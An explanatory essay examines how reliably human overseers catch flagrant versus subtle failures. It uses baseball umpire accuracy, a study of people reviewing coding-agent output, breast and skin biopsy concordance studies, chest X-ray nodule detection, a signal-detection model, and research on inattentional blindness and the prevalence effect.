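# Whether Human Overseers Catch Flagrant Failures and Miss Subtle Ones

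## What the claim says and how it is measured

Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, checks a piece of work, a decision or an output before anyone relies on it, and decides whether it goes through. Pathologists check biopsies, engineers check one another's code, moderators check online posts, and a growing number of people check the output of AI systems. A common belief is that overseers catch flagrant failures, whose signs are plain to anyone who looks at the item, and miss subtle ones. People also say that overseers are reliable on items that are clearly fine or clearly bad, and unreliable on those in between. These are different claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the other.

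Baseball umpires are an everyday example, and their accuracy is unusually well measured. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an imaginary rectangle called the strike zone, and a ball if it did not. Cameras track every pitch, so anyone can check the calls afterwards. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, major-league umpires in 2025 were right on 99.73% of pitches that were more than the width of a baseball from the edge of the zone, and on 82.2% of closer pitches. The closer pitches made up 39.5% of the calls and nearly all of the errors. Umpires made roughly eleven wrong calls per game, but they got one of the pitches farther from the edge wrong only about once every four games.

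An umpire sees every pitch, and a pitch is hard to call only when it passes close to the edge of the strike zone. Many failures are hard to catch for other reasons.

### Subtle, borderline and severe

A subtle failure is a definite failure whose signs are faint, hidden or easily taken for something normal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python functions with a coding agent, an AI system that edits code on its own. One function had to calculate members' balances by adding charges and subtracting refunds. In the flagrant version, it returned an empty result and failed the automatic checks. In the subtle version, it ignored refunds but passed the checks. No informed person would defend that code, since a member who had received a full refund would still show a balance. But people would notice the error only if they read the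 relevant line or tested a charge together with an equal refund.

A borderline case is an item so close to the line between two categories that informed people disagree about where it belongs. One example is a dropping curveball that clips the strike zone, which the rulebook defines as a three-dimensional box over home plate. The pitch is a strike under the rule, but umpires typically call it a ball. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of how Major League Baseball built its automated strike zone, reports that players complained when an early version called such pitches strikes. The league then flattened the box into a plane and moved the plane back to the middle of the plate, so that the machine's calls would better match the umpires'. Everybody could see where those pitches went, so looking more closely would not have settled the dispute over what to call them.

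A failure's severity, meaning how much harm it does, is separate from how easy it is to see. *MLB 2026* (Passan, 2026) describes two calls from the first days of a new system that lets players challenge an umpire's call and have cameras decide. One umpire called a strike on a pitch 4.3 inches outside the zone, the worst miss of those days. The batter challenged and won, but struck out anyway. In another game, with the tying run at the plate in the last inning, an umpire called a ball on a pitch that had caught the zone by 0.3 inches. Hardly anyone could have seen this second error, but it mattered more, because the batting team would have had two runners on base if the pitcher had not challenged.

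The refund defect can likewise be both severe and subtle. In a live payment system it would overcharge customers until someone noticed, whereas the version that returns an empty result would probably do little damage, because nobody would put it into use.

Overseers often use scores or first readers to sort items into the clearly acceptable, the clearly bad and an ambiguous middle. The middle can include both subtle failures, which a better test would expose, and borderline cases, which need a clearer rule. Some subtle failures never reach the middle. Anyone who sorted the coding tasks by whether the checks passed would have put the refund defect under "clearly acceptable".

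### Scoring an overseer

Scoring an overseer requires a reference answer, the verdict that counts as correct. It may come from the consensus of an expert panel or from errors the researchers planted. The catch rate (sensitivity, in medical writing) is the share of real failures the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate, which equals one minus specificity, is the share of acceptable items the overseer wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since an overseer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Prevalence is the share of items that are failures.

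The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which advises makers of medical tests, gives an example in which 51 of 220 patients have a disease, a prevalence of 23%. A new test flags 44 of the 51, a catch rate of 86.3%, and 1 of the 169 healthy patients, a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

Many studies have no reference answer and instead report agreement, which is how often two overseers, or one overseer on two occasions, give the same verdict. In the same example, an imperfect older test gives the same result as the new one for 211 of the 220 patients, or 95.9%. Both tests are wrong for seven of those 211, including six sick patients whom both miss. The new test misses only seven sick patients in all, so the older test misses nearly all of the same ones. Overseers who look at the same surface features of an item could easily miss the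 same failures too, and high agreement between them would then not show that their verdicts are correct.

Re-examining only the disagreements does not help, because it would miss the seven shared errors and can only raise the agreement figure. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve apparent agreement.

Agreement also depends on prevalence. If the example had four times as many healthy patients and both tests performed as before, overall agreement would rise to 97.5%. But the new test would flag 76.8% of the patients the older test flags, down from 90.9%. Two workplaces with equally good overseers can therefore report different agreement if their failure rates differ.

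Grading AI systems raises the same difficulty. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several automated ways of grading AI customer-service agents. Disagreement among graders cannot show which one is right, so the researchers had people label 120 episodes without seeing any automated verdict. The annotators differed on at least one label in 62 episodes and settled the reference labels for those in a meeting. The researchers chose episodes partly by how the automated graders had disagreed, so the sample may be harder than everyday work. Discussing disagreements also cannot catch a mistake that all the annotators made.

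Reference answers are least reliable for borderline items. The league says its automated strike zone has a margin of error of about a sixth of an inch, and Passan counted a dozen challenges among the first 175 that fell within that margin. The league also had to choose the zone's dimensions. *Inside Baseball* documents that, over seven years of trials, the league set the top of the zone at 56%, 51% and finally 53.5% of the batter's height, with a trial based on the batter's stance in between. Scoring rules also affect the measured error rate. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that the site used to count only near-certain errors against umpires. Dropping that tolerance adds about 1.5 wrong calls per 100 pitches, even when the umpires' calls are the same.

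Medicine has the same problem with diagnoses that depend on expert interpretation, such as those made from biopsies. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that current reporting guidance prefers the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" where labels can be uncertain. One study of breast pathology found that an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Low accuracy on borderline items may therefore reflect either a poor overseer or an unreliable answer key, and the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to determine which.

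### A model of a noisy judge

Signal detection theory, the study of how well people or machines tell a signal from noise, makes the claim about the middle of the scale precise. Suppose that each item has a badness *x*. The overseer perceives *x* plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, and flags the item whenever the perceived badness exceeds a cutoff *c*. A flag therefore requires an error larger than *c* − *x*. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the chance of that is

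P(flag) = Φ((*x* − *c*)/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

If an overseer's cutoff is exactly on the line between acceptable and bad, the formula gives Φ(0), or 50%, for an item on the line. The overseer is right 60% of the time for items a quarter of *s* from the line, 69% at half of *s*, 84% at one *s* and 98% at two. These percentages are the same on both sides of the line.

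Any judge, however careful and whether or not it is human, is least accurate near the cutoff if it measures with some noise and then applies a cutoff. The weak form of the claim, that overseers are less accurate on borderline cases than on extreme ones, is therefore true almost by construction, and we learn little from a study that only confirms it.

Umpires' calls fit the curve closely. Called Third's *The Anatomy of a Missed Call* sorts 379,155 calls from 2025 into bands by distance from the edge of the strike zone. The right-hand column below gives the formula's result at the middle of each band, with *s* set to 1.6 inches.

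| Distance from the edge | Umpires' accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 inches | 60.1% | 56% |
| 0.5 to 1 inch | 68.6% | 68% |
| 1 to 1.5 inches | 78.9% | 78% |
| 1.5 to 2 inches | 85.3% | 86% |
| 2 to 3 inches | 92.4% | 94% |
| Over 3 inches | 98.6% | above 97% |

A more careful estimate is nearly the same. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 842,456 pitches from twelve seasons that passed close to one edge of the zone and away from its corners. They estimated separately where umpires placed that edge and how gradually their calls changed from ball to strike across it. Converted to the terms used here, their 2026 figures put *s* at roughly 1.4 to 1.6 inches. Tennis looks similar. According to *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008), players and line judges locate a bounce to within 40 millimetres,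 and a simple model of perceptual noise explains the vast majority of challenged line calls.

Distinguishing *s* from *c* matters because they respond to different things. When challenges began in 2026, umpires moved their edge inward, towards the automated zone, while the sharpness of the edge continued its earlier trend. Lee and colleagues report that for changeups (a slower kind of pitch) near the edge, the share of pitches outside the zone that umpires called strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, while the share of pitches inside it that they called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Moving a cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a smaller *s*.

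A misplaced cutoff can also push accuracy below 50%. If a lenient overseer's cutoff lies one *s* beyond the proper line, the overseer flags a failure half of *s* past that line only 31% of the time. Such an overseer consistently misses most mild failures, and this consistency would look like reliability to anyone who measured only agreement.

The model fits subtle failures only if *x* measures how bad an item looks, because that is what the overseer responds to. A function that ignores refunds looks fine, though its true badness lies well past any sensible cutoff. With apparent badness as *x*, the formula yields catch rates far below one half, and the coding study found some. Its participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Nine of 12 fixed the refund error, but only 1 of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Noise around a well-placed cutoff cannot produce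 a rate that low.

People close to their own cutoff would presumably also feel torn, but participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. So poor accuracy on subtle failures is an empirical finding, unlike poor accuracy on borderline cases, which follows from the arithmetic. The participants' success with flagrant defects is much weaker evidence of what people notice unaided, because they could not hand in their work until the checks passed, and a comment beside the failed check described the problem.

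### Why one overall figure is not enough

Because overseers are less accurate on close cases, their overall score depends on how many of their cases are close. In 2025, minor-league umpires scored higher than major-league umpires, 93.1% to 92.8%. Yet FanGraphs found that the minor-league umpires were slightly worse on clear pitches (99.71% against 99.73%) and worse on close ones (81.6% against 82.2%). They scored higher overall because a smaller share of their pitches, 36.4%, were close. Minor-league pitchers have poorer control and miss the zone by more.

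Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that disease usually runs along a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, so a test's catch rate and false-alarm rate change with the cases in the sample. The same happens with human judges. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* reports that police examiners who assess people for drug use were less accurate at lower doses of every drug that one laboratory tested at more than one dose. The laboratory highlighted accuracy figures from people who had taken three and six times the usual prescription dose. Leaving out the hard cases can make almost any overseer look good, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that grade each item by difficulty.

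With such evidence in hand, four questions remain that the model cannot answer.

1. How wide is the poor zone? The formula fixes the shape of the dip in accuracy but not the size of *s*, nor how many items fall inside the dip. For major-league umpires about two calls in five are close. Where nearly everything lies far from the line, the dip hardly matters.

2. How much of the harm lies in it? If badness simply means harm, items just past the line are only slightly harmful and mistakes about them are cheap. Harm often has other sources. A wrong call with three balls and two strikes on the batter costs about seven times as much as one on the first pitch, by Called Third's estimate, wherever the ball crossed the plate.

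3. Does expertise narrow it? Self-described beginners in the coding study fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six people in one group and seven in the other. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such link with experience of AI agents. Training might shrink *s*, or it might only move the cutoff.

4. Is the flagrant end really safe? The model makes it so by assumption, with 99.9% accuracy at three *s* from the line, because it supposes that the overseer always looks. Suppose instead that with probability *q* the overseer's attention lapses and the item goes through. The chance of a flag becomes (1 − *q*)Φ((*x* − *c*)/*s*), which never exceeds 1 − *q* however bad the item is. At *q* = 10%, one glaring failure in ten gets past, and overseers who hardly ever meet a failure may lapse more often than that.

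## Biopsies and chest X-rays graded by difficulty

Doctors who read biopsies and X-rays are overseers whose work is unusually easy to grade, because researchers can show many of them the same slide or X-ray and compare each reading with an agreed answer. Biopsy diagnoses run along a continuum from harmless to cancerous that people have divided into categories, so a biopsy near a dividing line is a borderline case. A confirmed nodule on a chest X-ray is there whether or not anyone notices it, so a faint nodule is a subtle failure.

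### Breast and skin biopsies

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. A panel of three experienced breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses by reading every case alone and then discussing the ones on which they differed. Across the four diagnostic classes, the 115 pathologists agreed with the panel in 87% of readings of benign cases, 48% for atypia (an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it), 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts) and 96% for invasive cancer.

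The panel members' own first readings also matched the later consensus least often for atypia, at 80% of the time compared with 91% to 97% for the other classes. These figures overstate the panel's accuracy, since its members then took part in the discussions that settled the answers. All three members were internationally recognised specialists, so their lower agreement on atypia suggests that the class itself is partly responsible for the difficulty.

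Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, ran a similar test on moles and melanomas. They sorted 240 skin biopsies into five classes by the treatment each would need. Then 187 pathologists read 48 slides each, and their readings were compared with those of a panel of three skin specialists. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 92% of readings in class I, which covers ordinary and mildly abnormal moles that need nothing further. Agreement was 25% in class II, moderately abnormal moles that a surgeon might cut out with a narrow margin. It was 40% in class III, which includes severely abnormal moles and melanoma in situ, which has not yet invaded deeper tissue. It was 43% in class IV, thin invasive melanoma, and 72% in class V, thicker invasive melanoma.

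At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without knowing it. They repeated their own first classification 77% of the time for class I, 35% for class II, 60% for class III, 63% for class IV and 83% for class V. When two different pathologists read the same slide, the second agreed with the first 71%, 25%, 45%, 46% and 77% of the time, respectively. For class II, pathologists agreed with themselves only ten percentage points more often than with one another. Most of the disagreement about class II would probably remain even if every pathologist used the same boundaries between classes, because each of them is inconsistent in applying those boundaries.

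The 72% in class V counts against the idea that overseers are reliable at the extremes. About half of the errors there put the lesion in class IV, which calls for much the same surgery. But in 14% of readings of these thicker melanomas, the pathologist did not diagnose invasive melanoma, and in 3% the pathologist chose class I. Invasive cancer is the most severe finding in either set, but its signs can be faint. One of the 23 invasive cancers in the breast set was mostly DCIS with a tiny spot of invasion, and two of the three panel members missed the spot when they first read the slide.

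### Mistakes in two directions

The poor scores in the middle classes come partly from how researchers score the readings. A pathologist can mistake a middle class for a milder or a more serious one, but can mistake an end class in only one direction. In the noisy-judge model, someone who is right 84% of the time about an item at a given distance from a single dividing line is right only 68% of the time when there is a line at that distance on each side.

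The table below breaks down the readings in both studies. The last column counts every reading above the lowest class, which is what matters if the overseer only has to pass or flag an item.

| Panel's diagnosis | Same class | Milder class | More serious class | Anything above the lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: benign | 87% | – | 13% | 13% |
| Breast: atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 65% |
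| Breast: DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 94% |
| Breast: invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 99.5% |
| Skin: class I | 92% | – | 8% | 8% |
| Skin: class II | 25% | 63% | 13% | 37% |
| Skin: class III | 40% | 54% | 6% | 69% |
| Skin: class IV | 43% | 48% | 9% | 93% |
| Skin: class V | 72% | 28% | – | 97% |

With a single cutoff, accuracy does not dip in the middle of the scale. The share of flagged cases climbs steadily in both studies, and accuracy is poor mainly just above the cutoff. In the clearest example, thin invasive melanoma, pathologists named the exact class in only 43% of readings but put it above class I in 93%. The second figure is the relevant one for whether overseers would let a thin melanoma through as harmless. The first still matters to the patient, because if a pathologist calls a melanoma a class II mole, the surgeon may cut too narrow a margin.

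Still, the possibility of over-reading explains only part of the low scores. If every over-reading counted as correct, pathologists would score 65% on atypia, well below 87% for DCIS and 96% for invasive cancer. In the skin study, they would score 37%, 46%, 52% and 72% on the four classes above the lowest. Most errors on the middle categories were under-readings. The pathologists called 63% of class II readings class I, which looks more like leniency than random error around a well-placed cutoff.

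Leniency is an error only if the panel drew the line in the right place. To check how much the results depended on the panel, Elmore and colleagues also scored the skin readings against the most common diagnosis among participants with specialist training or certification in skin pathology, and against the most common diagnosis among all participants. Under each of the three standards, more than 40% of readings in classes II, III and IV were wrong. A strict panel therefore can't be the whole explanation, because participants often missed even their own group's most common diagnosis.

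Atypia also seems to be a very narrow class. If we fit the noisy-judge formula to its two error rates and treat all atypia cases as equally bad, the class is only about 1.3 times as wide as the typical error in a pathologist's judgement. Even if pathologists placed both boundary lines perfectly, they would identify atypia correctly only about 49% of the time, barely above the 48% they managed. This calculation is rough because it mixes each pathologist's inconsistency with differences between pathologists and between cases. But it suggests that telling pathologists to be stricter would do little for atypia, because they would just replace under-readings with over-readings.

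### Objections to the breast study

The breast study angered many pathologists. At a roundtable Halasey moderated for the laboratory magazine *CLP*, three of them argued that it did not represent real practice. Several of their points had already appeared as limitations in the study's discussion section, and the study's data help show how much each one matters.

Eric Walk, the chief medical officer of Roche Diagnostics, complained that Elmore and colleagues had stacked the set with difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of the set, against 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. This makes the overall agreement figure of 75.3% a poor guide to everyday work, but it affects the figures for each class much less. Elmore and colleagues included more atypia and DCIS to measure agreement on them more precisely, and argued that nobody could slip so many test cases unnoticed into a pathologist's daily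 routine. Of the 94 participants who completed the training attached to the study, 23% said they always saw cases like these in their own work, 51% often and 22% sometimes.

Another objection was that participants saw only one slide per case, whereas in practice pathologists can look at more slides or order special stains. Elmore and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had used one slide to encourage participation. More evidence would probably have helped with some cases. But the panel judged the same slides, so the lack of further slides does not explain why participants disagreed with the panel.

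David Dabbs, the chief of pathology at Magee-Womens Hospital in Pittsburgh, said that when a needle biopsy might show either atypia or low-grade DCIS, many pathologists deliberately choose atypia. They know that the surgeon will then remove the whole lesion, and a pathologist can make the more serious diagnosis on better evidence. A study that compares single readings with a panel would count this sensible choice as an error. It could explain some of the DCIS readings that came back as atypia, but those were only 7% of DCIS readings. The most common error by far was to call atypia benign, and this caution cannot explain that, because a benign diagnosis would not normally lead to surgery.

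The critics also noted that pathologists usually show difficult cases to a colleague, which the study did not allow. The participants had some sense of when they needed help, agreeing with the panel on 63% of the readings for which they wanted a second opinion and on 82% of the rest. But they did not want a second opinion on most readings, and those contained nearly half of all the disagreements with the panel. Second opinions on request could therefore have corrected only a little over half of the disagreements, even if the colleague had always sided with the panel. Dabbs's hospital avoids this limit by having a second pathologist review every needle biopsy, including the benign ones.

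Walk also thought the study had too few breast specialists, since 95% of participants had no fellowship training in the field. Expertise helped a little. Participants whom colleagues regarded as experts, or who had completed a fellowship, agreed with the panel on 79% of readings, compared with 74% for the others. Agreement was 80% among those who read at least 20 breast cases a week and 72% among those who read fewer than five.

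Later work with specialists confirms that some of these cases have no settled answer. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 breast pathology experts from the UK and Ireland whether atypia was present in ten biopsies that local groups had failed to agree on. The experts were unanimous on two cases and split seven to six on two others. Two consensus meetings raised their overall agreement from 64.1% to 77.2%. The majority changed sides on two cases, though fewer experts voted the second time. The experts also disagreed about what counted as evidence, with some treating a loss of polarity (the orderly orientation of cells in a tissue) as a sign of atypia and others as a sign against it.

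The most serious objection concerns the reference answers. Walk pointed out that nobody knew which of the women later developed invasive cancer, so the study could not show who had been right about any particular slide. Elmore and colleagues agreed that there was no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted outcomes better than the participants'. When they replaced the panel's answer with the participants' most common one in 17 disputed cases, the results changed little. This makes it less likely that the panel's judgments were unusual, but it doesn't show whether they were right. The 48% for atypia is therefore more safely treated as a measure of agreement than of accuracy. The 96% for invasive cancer is easier to accept as accuracy, because the panel and the participants almost always reached that diagnosis independently.

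### Where the errors fall in practice

Test sets contain far more difficult cases than ordinary work, so accuracy by class does not show which classes produce the most errors in ordinary work. In the skin study, Elmore and colleagues accounted for this with figures from a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest, where 83.1% of diagnoses were class I, 8.3% class II, 4.5% class III, 2.2% class IV and 1.9% class V. Multiplying each share by the error rate for that class gives the expected number of errors in each class.

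| Class | Biopsies per 1,000 | Readings that match the panel | Errors per 1,000 biopsies | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 831 | 92% | 65 | 38% |
| II | 83 | 25% | 62 | 36% |
| III | 45 | 40% | 27 | 16% |
| IV | 22 | 43% | 12 | 7% |
| V | 19 | 72% | 5 | 3% |

Classes II to IV, the middle of the range, make up 15% of the biopsies but 59% of the errors. Pathologists read class I most accurately, with an error rate of 8%, but it still accounts for 38% of the errors because it makes up five-sixths of the biopsies. Class II, which they read least accurately, accounts for slightly less.

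A reviewer looking for these errors would have no panel diagnosis and could sort the biopsies only by the pathologist's reading. This gives much the same result. Readings in classes II to IV would make up about 15% of the total and contain about 58% of the errors. Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel would confirm only 26% of class II readings, 35% of class III and 51% of class IV. Nearly all the other errors would be in biopsies the pathologist had called class I, where a panel would confirm 92% of readings.

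Most of these errors do little harm. When pathologists over-read a class I mole, they usually called it class II, and the patient might have a little more skin removed. The most serious errors confuse invasive melanoma with the two mildest classes. On the same figures, about 41 in every 1,000 biopsies would be invasive melanoma, and pathologists would put four or five of those in class I or II. They would also diagnose invasive melanoma in about six biopsies that the panel would put in class I or II. Together these make up only about 6% of all the errors, so the number of errors in a class and its error rate are both poor guides to how much harm those errors do.

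The estimate of six false melanomas is shaky, because more than half of it depends on four readings, out of 935, in which a pathologist mistook a class I mole for invasive melanoma. The health plan's figures also come from ordinary pathologists' diagnoses. If those pathologists graded biopsies too low as often as the participants did, the higher classes are more common than the table assumes, and the classes in the middle probably account for more of the errors.

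### Faint nodules on chest X-rays

A lung nodule is a small, roughly round growth that may be an early cancer. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) explain in *Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation* that a nodule on a chest X-ray is hard to distinguish from a bundle of blood vessels or a place where two ribs cross. They report that radiologists miss around 20% of lung cancers on chest X-rays.

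Much of the research on this uses a set of 247 chest X-rays from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT), of which 154 show a single nodule and 93 show none. According to *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), the set comes with biopsy-level evidence about its nodules, and a consensus of radiologists sorted them into five levels of subtlety, from extremely subtle to obvious. The biopsy-level evidence avoids the main weakness of the atypia cases, because it shows that a nodule a reader missed was really there.

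In *The impact of radiology expertise upon the localization of subtle pulmonary lesions* (Robinson, Brennan and colleagues, 2016), ten radiologists each read 40 chest X-rays twice. Nineteen of the X-rays contained one nodule, whose subtlety had been established on the same five-level scale. The radiologists caught fewer nodules as the nodules became subtler. The five chest specialists caught an average of 47.9% and the other five 38.9%, so even the specialists missed more than half. The specialists' advantage was mainly on the subtler nodules. Their catch rates were similar across the middle level and the two subtler levels, whereas the other radiologists' rate dropped significantly from the middle level to the next subtler one.

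This suggests that expertise can make detection depend less on difficulty, at least a little. However, with 19 nodules there are only about four at each difficulty level, and without false-alarm rates, the specialists' lead might only mean that they were more willing to call a shadow a nodule.

In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) told all participants that a nodule was present, so the results did not depend on how ready they were to report one. They tracked the eyes of 26 people who searched 148 of the JSRT images and had to look at the nodule while pressing a button. The nine participants with no training in radiology located fewer than a quarter of the nodules on average and struggled even with those that the radiologists had ranked as obvious. Whether a failure is flagrant or subtle can therefore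 depend on the overseer's training.

Alexander and colleagues then grouped the participants by accuracy. The most accurate group was ahead at the easier levels, as expected given how the groups were formed. Whether it was also ahead at the subtlest level is unclear, because the paper reports a lead there in the main text but no significant one in a figure caption. The most accurate readers were quick with obvious nodules and slow with extremely subtle ones, while the least accurate tended to guess after about eight seconds whatever the image. The most accurate readers may have persisted partly because they knew there was something to find, which a radiologist in a clinic does not know.

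### When readers' own scores define difficulty

Performance fell much more steeply with difficulty in *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* (Schalekamp, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2014), a study of a fungal lung infection. Seven readers gave each of 210 lungs a suspicion score of up to 100, and CT scans, which are far more detailed than X-rays, showed that 78 were infected. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a reader would score an infected lung higher than a healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This chance was 0.995 for obvious infections, 0.954 for moderately subtle ones, 0.809 for subtle ones and 0.579 for very subtle ones. If a score above 50 counts as a detection, the average reader found 16 of the 17 obvious infections but only 2 of the 25 very subtle ones.

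But the researchers defined subtlety by the readers' own scores. An infection was obvious if the seven readers' average was above 75 and very subtle if it was below 25. This largely guarantees the result. If seven scores average less than 25, at most three can be above 50, so the catch rate for a very subtle case could not exceed 43%. If they average more than 75, at least four must be above 50, so the catch rate for an obvious case could not fall below 57%. Catch rates would fall somewhat with subtlety even if all the infections were equally visible, because some lungs would get low scores by chance.

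The definition is still somewhat informative, because it shows that the readers often overlooked the same infections. Some of those infections were detectable. When the readers also saw a version of the X-ray with the ribs digitally removed, they found an average of 8 very subtle cases instead of 2, though their false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%. Others may not have been visible at all, because this infection develops quickly and the CT scans came an average of 2.6 days after the X-rays.

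There is also some doubt about how the JSRT difficulty levels were set. Maruyama, Muramatsu and Shimosegawa (2025) write that they came from an experiment with 20 observers, whereas Alexander and colleagues, like the 2022 paper, describe a consensus of radiologists. If Maruyama and colleagues are right, comparing those 20 observers' scores with the levels would reveal little, because the levels were based on those scores. The levels would still be a fair test of later readers, whose scores played no part in setting them. If later readers' accuracy also fell as the difficulty level rose, that would show that nodules hard for one group are hard for another.

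A physical measurement avoids the problem. *Optimal Dose Levels in Screening Chest CT*, from 2013, reports how often radiologists found nodules of known diameter on CT. At the standard radiation dose, they caught between 85% and 95% of solid nodules at every size from 5 to 12 millimetres, and the differences were not statistically significant. At the lowest dose, which makes the image noisier, they caught 66% of the 5-millimetre nodules and 82% to 89% of the larger ones. So the same nodule can be easy or hard to find depending on image quality, and better images can nearly remove the difference in detection rates between small and large nodules.

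The features that make a nodule hard to find also differ from reader to reader. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, a 2026 study of routine practice, compares two radiologists. The first had nearly six times the odds of finding a nodule if it was larger than 8 millimetres, and was less likely to find hazy nodules or those next to blood vessels. The second, who found more nodules overall, showed no statistically significant weakness for any feature, though there were similar tendencies for nodules near vessels or in the centre of the lung. An average over many readers can therefore hide that some have trouble with more kinds of nodules than others.

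The largest recent set of readings comes from ordinary health screening in Japan. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, examined 1,847 X-rays on which a screening programme had found a suspected lung cancer. Two physicians had read each X-ray, and the researchers treated the second, an expert, as the reference. The first readers had found 59.3% of the lesions. A radiologist who did not see the tested AI systems' output graded each lesion's visibility: 168 were very subtle, 620 subtle, 545 moderately subtle and 514 well visible. Both the first readers and the AI systems detected a smaller share of the less visible lesions.

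The true catch rate is probably lower, because lesions that both physicians overlooked never entered the sample. But these were suspected cancers, and some would have turned out to be harmless. The first readers raised about 2 false alarms per 1,000 normal X-rays. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the researchers drew the normal X-rays from those that the two-physician system had already passed.

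The first readers missed about 750 lesions in total. Even if they had missed all the very subtle lesions, those would make up only 22% of the misses. At least 78% of the missed lesions were therefore ones that the radiologist graded as easier to see. As with the class I moles, the hardest group was too small to account for most of the errors.

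## Obvious findings and high-risk people that experts miss

Most of the radiologists and pathologists in those studies knew what they were looking for and saw it often, because researchers had filled the test sets with abnormal cases. In ordinary work, a failure may be one that nobody asked the overseer to look for, or it may turn up once in several hundred items. Experts then miss things that are obvious to anyone looking for them. Doctors and judges who predict what will happen to a person also miss some of the people at highest risk, even though the warning signs are in the file.

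### Looking for nodules and missing a gorilla

Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it. All 24 saw it when the researchers showed them the same slice afterwards, so the picture was not hard to see. None of 25 people without medical training noticed the gorilla during the search.

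Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. They were concentrating on telling nodules (small round growths) from blood vessels, and they missed something that looked different from a nodule. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers that tested for the effect in radiology. Unlike the gorilla study, some of them used findings that matter to patients. In one of the most informative experiments, *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues had 50 radiologists check CT scans for lung cancer. The final scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, which 66% of them missed. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass. Neither experience nor skill at finding lung nodules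 predicted who would miss it.

The 66% miss rate is probably higher than in a clinic, where a radiologist is usually responsible for the whole scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists learn to look for incidental findings, abnormalities that are not the reason for the scan, and may have separate search routines for them. A lung nodule is an incidental finding when the doctor ordered the scan to check for pneumonia. The breast mass was flagrant to radiologists with a broad task, but most of those with a narrow task missed it, so whether a failure is flagrant depends on the overseer's task as well as on the item.

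### Failures that hardly ever turn up

Even overseers who know exactly what to look for miss a larger share of it when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rays of packed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

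One explanation is that people raise their cutoff when failures are rare. Most items that look a bit like failures are then harmless, so it makes sense to demand more evidence. Suppose failures look worse than acceptable items by three times *s*, the spread of the overseer's perceptual error. If half of all items are failures, an overseer who wants to make as few errors as possible should put the cutoff halfway between the two kinds, and will miss 6.7% of failures. If only 1% are failures, the overseer should use a much higher cutoff, and will miss 51% of them. At that 1% rate, moving from the halfway cutoff to the higher one reduces total errors per 1,000 items from about 67 to about 6, but increases missed failures from fewer than one to about five.

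By this standard, missing more of the targets when they are rare can be rational. It is a bad policy only when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with cancers and bombs. In the example, the cutoff should stay where it was if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The other main explanation is that people stop searching too soon. Someone who has looked at hundreds of bags and found nothing learns to give up quickly, and so never sees targets in the parts of the image they skipped. A higher cutoff instead makes people dismiss targets they have seen.

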